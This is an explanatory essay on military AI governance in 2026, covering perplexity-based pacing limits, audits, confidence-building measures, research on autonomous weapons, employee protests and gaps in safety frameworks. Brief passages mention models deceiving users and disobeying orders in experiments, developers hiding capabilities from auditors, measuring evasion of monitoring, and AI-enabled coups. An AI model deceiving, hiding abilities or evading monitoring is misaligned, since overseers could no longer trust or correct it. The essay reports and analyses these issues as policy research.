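A civilian proposal from November 2026 shows how hard it is to choose what to measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and not cross a limit until people had better ways to understand and monitor AI. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea in a post on 30 November but did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a violator,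 according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcoming shared measures but objecting that a developer could easily make its score look worse without weakening the model, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

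Perplexity is calculated from the probability, p, that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. The average of −ln p is called the loss, which is lower for better models, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Suppose a model with a loss of 0.70 is trained to give a probability of one in a million to a harmless word that makes up 1% of the test. Each appearance of the word now contributes 13.8 to the total, so the loss rises to about 0.83, although the model is as capable as before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year since. If OpenAI uses the same units, this would hide six years of progress at the old rate, or ten months at the new one.

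Germany and Japan evaded treaty limits on warship tonnage in the 1930s by understating the size of their ships. Inspectors under the INF Treaty guarded against this kind of cheating by opening a missile canister at random. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe a similar check for AI in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Auditors would read the training code and data, then briefly retrain the model to bring out any abilities the developer had hidden. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would probably notice blatant cheating, but that some changes to training would be hard to classify as cheating or honest research.

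The proposal has two other measurement problems. OpenAI tested its models on its own private code, so nobody else can repeat the measurement, and Anthropic's models split text into smaller pieces, which lowers their score per piece, as Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. A shared test set scored by a third party could largely fix both problems. It would not address Kaplan's other objection, that perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns after it has been trained to predict text. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index, compared with o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan would add direct measures of capability, of whether models can evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research.

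### Confidence-building measures

Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for AI arms control, since countries are still working out what they want from the technology. Confidence-building measures require less of countries. Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Paul Scharre developed many of the proposed measures for military AI in 2020 and 2021, before Horowitz became the Pentagon official responsible for Directive 3000.09. They drew on Cold War examples such as the hotline the superpowers set up after the Cuban missile crisis and their 1972 agreement on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they met at sea.

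In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California, published the results of a workshop on confidence-building measures for general-purpose models. Participants discussed crisis hotlines, sharing of incident reports, published descriptions of models and their limits, watermarks for AI-generated content, joint exercises to find weaknesses, and shared data and tests. At the time, OpenAI's usage policy still banned military use. Companies could adopt several of these measures on their own, but a published description of a commercial model may reveal little about a version adapted for classified work.

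*Incident hotlines.* If an autonomous boat malfunctions and rams a foreign patrol vessel, its owner needs to explain quickly that this was not an attack. Chris Meserole, whom Fujimoto and Benz cite, warned in 2023 that an accident with military AI would be exceedingly hard to de-escalate if the other side took it for aggression. A hotline can deliver the explanation, but the other side may not believe it, and the owner may not know why the software failed. Armed forces could prepare by keeping detailed logs and agreeing in advance which parts they would share. The records that the Senate's draft defence bill would require could also serve this purpose.

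*Notification of tests.* The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. A similar rule could cover large trials of drone swarms near a border or in disputed waters, so that neighbours would not mistake them for an attack. The rule suits physical tests best, because armed forces may update software every week, making notice of each change impractical, and a trial of a planning assistant would not alarm other countries if they could not see it.

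*Marking autonomous systems.* Ships, aircraft and vehicles could carry lights or radio signals that show when no person is controlling them. A foreign captain would then know not to expect a human reaction and could keep a greater distance, but might also feel freer to seize or shoot at a vessel with nobody aboard. Marking makes sense for peacetime patrols, but few commanders would want to reveal their drones in war. It is also harder when an operator can switch a craft between manual and autonomous control, because the signal would have to change with each switch.

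*Shared testing standards.* Rivals could agree on how to test a military system without showing each other the results. A standard for language models might require testers to ask every question several times, in several languages, and with and without a mention of a test, since each of these could change the answer in the wargame experiments. Armed forces have a reason to comply because they want their own systems to work, and no inspector has to enter a base. An outsider could not tell whether a country had followed the standard or had fielded a system that failed. But a good standard would still help with the many accidents that come from ignorance rather than cheating. AI safety researchers could contribute more here than to any of the other measures.

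Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control of nuclear decisions. Fujimoto and Benz illustrate the value of human control with Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose computer system reported five incoming American missiles in September 1983. He was supposed to notify his superiors of an attack, but he distrusted the system and declared a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds, which the system reported as missiles.

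Petrov was useful because he could doubt the machine and act on his doubts. A promise of human control would mean more if states also promised to give such officers a second source of information and permission to question the system. Outsiders could not verify that states had done this. Still, Fujimoto and Benz suggest that rivals may want to insist on human control of each other's weapons, however little they trust the humans, because a fully autonomous system optimised for military goals could be worse. Each side then has an interest in helping the other avoid a false alarm, and they could share safeguard designs as well as exchange promises.

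### Should AI researchers lead?

Fujimoto and Benz, of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, argue that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks in the past but that its diplomats and inspectors are not ready for AI. They say the present risks of military AI call for new methods, and that AI researchers must take a leading role in developing them with arms-control experts. They want research on verification tools, cooperation between adversaries, and how to notice when people are gradually losing control of military systems.

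The claim that arms control has succeeded in the past is the easiest to attack, and Fujimoto and Benz discuss several of its critics. Some argue that agreements can make war more likely by upsetting the balance of power, and others that agreements cannot change the interests that cause conflict. The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent, because governments never agreed on formal verification for a technology that is spread across many companies and has mostly civilian uses. Fujimoto and Benz reply that these obstacles make the risks more urgent, which is a reason to want arms control but doesn't show that it would work.

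Their technical argument is better. Diplomatic experience does not equip a negotiator to judge whether an inspector can replay a training run or whether a developer has gamed a perplexity score. They also raise a problem that older treaties did not have. In experiments, AI models have deceived their users and disobeyed orders. If two countries sign an agreement in good faith but rely on AI to run their forces, one might break it without meaning to, and its rival could not tell whether the violation was deliberate.

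An inspector can count missiles or the chips in a data centre whatever a model advises, so they go too far in concluding that no arms-control agreement could realistically be enforced if armed forces deployed such models today. Their argument applies only to agreements about how AI behaves, for which there are no good checks anyway.

Whether researchers should lead is less clear. The INF detector required physicists, but it also required negotiators to establish that the dispute was only about whether a missile carried one warhead or three. Without such a narrow question, even an excellent detector would have been of little use. Most AI verification research still has no similarly narrow question to answer for military use. Papers such as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which appeared at the same 2026 machine-learning conference as Fujimoto and Benz's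 paper, show that AI researchers are already working on verification, but for computing clusters in general.

Many of the best-qualified researchers work for companies that sell models to armed forces, and their employers have an interest in which limits states adopt. Fujimoto and Benz cite the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, as an example of how experts can help. A similar forum for AI would need both Chinese and American researchers who can speak without their employers' approval. It could start with something much smaller than a treaty, such as agreeing on how to test whether a military model gives the same advice when asked the same question twice.

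## How far AI safety research and institutions cover military use by late 2026

Since 2024, AI researchers have published papers about military use, and hundreds of employees at frontier developers have protested against it. But most of the reports, laws and company frameworks that define the scope of AI safety still leave out armed forces. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the field's work concerns war, so the evidence consists of examples.

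### Two papers for machine-learning researchers

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) made the blind-spot claim at one of the main machine-learning conferences, in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. They wrote that autonomous weapons were getting much less attention than superintelligent AI, although the danger from the weapons requires fewer assumptions about future technology. Like Khlaaf, they did not count papers to support the claim.

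They assume, as a concession to supporters of the weapons, that the machines will obey basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than soldiers do. Even then, they argue, a government that risks machines instead of soldiers faces less political backlash for going to war, so it may do so more often. Between equal powers, small clashes become easier to start and may escalate. A weaker country that cannot kill an invader's soldiers may turn to terrorism or assassination instead. Better machines make all of this worse, so engineers cannot solve the problem by improving the machines.

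Whether total deaths rise depends on how many extra wars there are, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues do not estimate. If automation cuts the deaths in each war by a share c, total deaths rise when the number of wars grows by more than c/(1 − c). For example, 25% more wars would cancel out a 20% cut, and twice as many wars would cancel out a 50% cut. Bogosian noted that remotely piloted drones may already have part of this effect.

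The paper also warns that governments that see machine learning as a critical weapons technology may restrict publications, travel and exports, as they did with nuclear science. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think such restrictions would harm AI research without stopping the weapons. For example, the V-Bat drone, made by the American company Shield AI, needs a chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second, far below the American export threshold at the time of 4,800 trillion. Limits on large training clusters would miss such drones for the same reason.

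They recommended that armed forces never send autonomous weapons into combat without a meaningful human presence alongside them, and that watchdogs and journalists have access to their operations. They also asked AI researchers to resist the use of large pretrained models in weapons, because general models would make it easier to build machines that can fight without people nearby.

A second paper, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, had a co-author from the US Army War College, Paul Lushenko. It proposes extra oversight for any military system that meets two criteria:

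1. The system needs machine learning to function, and therefore has risks such as failing in unfamiliar surroundings or getting worse after deployment.
2. Machine learning contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, with some autonomy, whether or not a person supervises.

The Harpy drone would not meet the definition, because it follows radar signals in a simple and predictable way. Lavender would meet it, and a language model that ranks suspected missile launchers for a commander probably would too. The definition therefore covers much of the decision support that the Geneva talks leave out. The phrase "some degree of autonomy" is its weak point, because an armed force could interpret it narrowly.

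The five policy proposals are to:

- ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions, even under human oversight, and ban or tightly restrict AI advice on nuclear strategy;
- develop international testing standards through a voluntary consortium of states;
- ban "AI generals", systems that give orders to human soldiers;
- clarify when civilian data centres, models and researchers become lawful military targets;
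- have universities and companies declare how they separate civilian from military research, and protect students from being drawn into classified work without their consent.

The proposal on lawful targets raises a problem that AI safety researchers rarely discuss. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian object can become a military target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. A data centre that serves both a targeting staff and a hospital might meet that condition.

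Under the proposed consortium, each government would test its own systems with its own staff, so it would not have to reveal secrets. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues also suggest that the consortium could coordinate audits and verify compliance, which would bring back Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between reassurance and secrecy.

Both papers argue that AI researchers should be more involved. The second describes them as largely isolated from military governance, while armed forces complain of lacking AI expertise. It also cites research on how people respond to a machine's advice, which the language-model wargames did not test. In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues reported two experiments in which people put too much trust in AI recommendations about whether to kill.

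### Letters and court briefs from employees

In early 2026, as Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon broke down, more than 100 Google AI employees wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. They wanted Google to bar the use of Gemini for surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. An open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to keep refusing the same two uses.

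Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 employees had signed the open letter by 27 February. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon that day. By 10 March the letter had nearly 900 signatures, according to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026). Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

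Employees also took their objections to court. On 9 March, 37 people, including Dean, backed the first brief (MLex, *OpenAI, Google workers back Anthropic's US challenge to risk designation*, 2026). Two weeks later the number was nearly 50 (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon*, 2026). The employees argued that the Pentagon should have cancelled the contract instead of punishing Anthropic, and that no available AI could reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting. In June, Google and OpenAI employees again warned the court about autonomous weapons (Briseño, *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud*, 2026).

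In his blog post *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*, Irpan (2026) accepted that the government may choose its contracts and may dislike restrictions that limit its control over operations, but he thought the supply chain designation was retribution. The work needed to gather everything the government holds on a citizen now protects people from surveillance, and he worried that AI could do that work cheaply. He opposed autonomous weapons, with a possible exception for shooting down a missile already in the air when people would react too slowly.

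Most of these protests repeated Anthropic's two limits, so they did not address software that ranks targets for a person to approve. ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reported that more than 560 Google employees later went further, asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work because harmful uses could happen without their knowledge. Their concern is consistent with how little a developer can see on a classified network. Google had given way to its employees over Project Maven, but this time it signed its classified deal anyway.

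In Tech Justice Law Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026), filed in support of neither party, five human rights groups objected that Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about full autonomy while ignoring the existing human cost of AI-assisted targeting. They said the Maven Smart System had relied on Claude during the dispute.

The laws of war require people to check targets before an attack. The brief's main argument is that these checks would use up much of the time AI saves, so an army could keep the extra speed only by skipping them. This goes too far, because AI can also speed up work that involves no legal judgment. If sorting intelligence takes five hours and legal review takes one, software that does the sorting in minutes makes the whole process almost six times faster without shortening the review. The danger is that commanders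 will use the saved time to attack more targets without adding reviewers. The Pentagon's figure of 2,000 targets in 96 hours averages about one every three minutes, though many officers may have worked in parallel.

The brief also mentions an American strike on a girls' school in Iran, which reportedly resulted from outdated targeting data. The incident shows why testing a model alone is not enough, since a model can summarise an old record accurately and still lead to an attack on the wrong building. The reported cause does not establish that Claude contributed to the error.

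### Safety organisations and their funding

The Future of Life Institute remains the clearest example of a safety organisation that works on weapons. It comments on the Geneva talks and funds outside research on the subject. In September 2024 it gave the Federation of American Scientists $1.5 million for 18 months of work on AI and global risk, according to the federation's *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024). Military autonomy is only one of the topics, alongside nuclear weapons, biology and cybersecurity.

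The subject has also reached people choosing a career in AI safety. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to effective altruism, published a long interview that Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025 with Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote its first policy on autonomous weapons. Scharre expects competition for speed to push people out of decisions over several decades, although American officers generally want to keep them in. He fears a "flash war" similar to the "flash crashes" on stock exchanges, in which trading algorithms reacted to each other too quickly for people to intervene. Rival armies have no shared way to pause fighting as exchanges can halt trading.

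Scharre also gave an example of a warning system that failed because of its data. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of an American surprise attack from signs such as stocks in blood banks. Soviet intelligence officers had an incentive to send in reports, so much of the data was worthless. A modern version would also have no examples of a nuclear surprise attack on which to be trained or tested. Some military uses may therefore never meet Khlaaf's demand for evidence.

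AI could make war more likely because countries can't compare two swarming algorithms as easily as they can count an enemy's aircraft, so both sides may expect to win. It could also make war less likely, because better surveillance makes surprise attacks harder to prepare.

Safety researchers have also studied the danger that a few people might use AI to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI loyal to one person could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation would-be dictators have needed. Simmons-Edler and colleagues had made a similar point about machines that replace troops. This research deals directly with armed forces, but it is mainly about whom their AI obeys, and solving that problem would not by itself stop an army from bombing the wrong building.

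*“AI Ethics” Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use*, an AI researcher's article in the left-wing American magazine Current Affairs, gives a harsher assessment. It blames the silence about war partly on military funding. The Pentagon spent more than $3 billion on basic research in 2022, although the share that went to AI is unknown. The article also blames a Silicon Valley worldview in which the United States is a force for good, so warnings about "bad actors" never include its armed forces.

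The funding explanation is too simple, since researchers with military grants publish on war. The ARMOR test, for example, had US Navy funding. But it penalised refusals, which suggests that funding may influence which questions researchers study more than whether they study war. The point about bad actors is stronger, and the developers' safety frameworks support it.

The available funding figures are small and hard to compare:

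- Founders Pledge announced a fund for global catastrophic risks in 2022, with autonomous weapons among its subjects.
- It now supports confidence-building measures for military AI. It estimates that unofficial dialogues between rival powers that involve the United States receive $1 million to $4 million a year from all philanthropic sources, according to Founders Pledge.
- One of its grants gave $250,000 to the Pacific Forum for talks among American, Chinese and Russian experts on nuclear weapons and other catastrophic risks, according to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025).
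- In the first half of 2026 the fund spent more than $1 million on the risks of frontier AI, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026).

None of these amounts is for military AI alone. The highest estimate for the dialogues is $4 million, one fiftieth of the maximum value of a single Pentagon agreement with a frontier AI developer.

Governments can spend much more. On 1 June 2026, DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced AI Forge, a forum for university research on interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to attack for national security purposes. Each project would receive $750,000 to $3 million, according to *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026), a post on a company blog about grants. This money would apply safety researchers' methods to military problems, as critics of the blind spot wanted. It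 could also give the Pentagon a lot of influence over what those researchers study, a risk raised in both Simmons-Edler papers.

There seems to be no public count of the people at safety organisations who work on military AI. A useful count would separate research on weapons, decision support and nuclear command from general work on great-power conflict. It would also need a total for the whole field, because military work could grow and still become a smaller share of the field.

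### What reports, laws and frameworks leave out

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* in November 2026. Researchers from Renmin University, a Beijing safety institute and the University of Cambridge led the project. The paper calls military uses "an important part of AI safety governance" but does not examine them, so its assessment of 24 countries' readiness for frontier AI omits their armed forces.

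*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, August 2026) examined rules in places that host no frontier developer, including Israel, India, South Korea and Britain. It left out all defence and national security instruments, although defence was one of six measures in the composite score used to check the choice of jurisdictions.

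The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio led, covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control and effects on work, among other subjects, but has no section on armed forces' own use of AI. Several laws and official bodies also have limits:

| Law or body | What it leaves out | Likely reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Member states are responsible for national security |
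| Council of Europe's AI convention | Matters of national defence | The organisation's founding statute excludes defence |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Military uses | States agreed on a civilian mandate |
| California's SB 53 | Lawful activity of the federal government, when defining catastrophic risk | States have little power over federal agencies |

The EU AI Act's military exemption covers only AI that is "exclusively" for military use, so a general-purpose model that a company also sells to civilians is not exempt just because an army buys it. The exemption could cover a version built only for armed forces. As developers make more of these military models, more of their work may fall outside the act.

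SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. But if the Pentagon used the same model to plan a lawful strike, the resulting deaths would not count as a catastrophe under that law, however many there were. New York's RAISE Act also regulates developers rather than armed forces.

Developers' frameworks have a similar gap. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* tracked three abilities: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI's own improvement. It did not track how well a model identifies military targets. Developers add safeguards to stop criminals from using models to break into networks, but by January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use its models for offensive cyber operations. The frameworks treat this ability as a danger mainly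 when the wrong person has it. Khlaaf and West argue that safety engineers would also examine harm from the intended use.

State AI safety institutes have closer ties to the armed forces. In November 2024 the American institute set up a task force with the Pentagon and other agencies to test models in areas that include conventional military capabilities. The British institute announced in 2025 that it would work with the defence ministry's research laboratory. This work mainly concerns how a model could help an enemy or a criminal. Neither institute is publicly known to have the power to approve how its own country's forces use a model.

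### How good the reasons are

Lack of legal competence is a good reason for the EU and the Council of Europe to leave out military use, because their members never gave them power over national defence. The members can still make their own rules. Britain, for instance, published guidance on military AI in 2024 that proposes certification, outside audits and some absolute prohibitions, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues. Lack of legal competence also does not explain why reports leave the subject out, since writing about armed forces requires no legal power over them.

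The reason Schwab and colleagues explain best for leaving out defence is **secrecy**. They wanted to record missing rules as well as existing ones, but governments often don't publish defence rules. A researcher who finds nothing cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist, so any count would be incomplete. They also point out that many civilian AI laws exempt defence. These points justify leaving defence out of the totals, but not necessarily out of the whole study. They could have listed published military rules separately and marked the rest "coverage uncertain", a label their method already had for searches that researchers could not complete.

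The need to keep rival states involved probably explains the UN panel's limits and the Bletchley Declaration's omission of military use. This compromise is sensible at the start, but it becomes harder to defend once armed forces use the models that civilian experts are studying. The World Internet Conference gave only its research focus as a reason for leaving out military AI. Its contributors include Huawei, ZTE and other large Chinese companies as well as Western safety groups, and they might have found it difficult to write a chapter on the subject together.

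A civilian report could address part of the problem without investigating any army, using secret documents, or needing any government to admit anything about its forces. It could explain how models' answers change when someone repeats a question, and recommend that any user who makes life-or-death decisions test for this.

### Armed forces outside the United States

The letters, contracts and court cases of 2026 concern American companies and the Pentagon, partly because outsiders can study both. American judges publish rulings, journalists can obtain contracts, and employees can sign letters with some legal protection. Employees of Chinese or Russian companies would take a greater risk by protesting, so the absence of similar protests there is weak evidence of what they think.

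Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 examples of military systems from nine countries, based on public information from 2019 to 2024. Twelve are American, but the US has only four of the 14 systems they describe as deployed. Russia also has four, Iran has two, and Israel, Ukraine, Turkey and Estonia have one each. The list is not exhaustive, and public sources probably omit many Chinese systems. All three Chinese entries are demonstrations. AI safety work focused on contract terms in Washington would not cover most of the deployed systems on this list.

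China deserves more attention than it gets in these debates. By 2021, an estimated 48 universities and 45 companies there were working on unmanned or autonomous underwater vehicles, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues. Chinese and Western researchers have cooperated on frontier AI safety, including in the World Internet Conference project, but that cooperation has not covered military use.

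People in the places where armed forces use AI also have little part in the discussion. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected Americans, and the employees' open letter covered only domestic surveillance. Neither would prevent mass surveillance of people in Gaza or Iran, which could help an army choose targets there. The brief from human rights groups is unusual because it begins with the people under attack. To follow its example, researchers would need records of which strikes used AI, and armed forces seldom release them.
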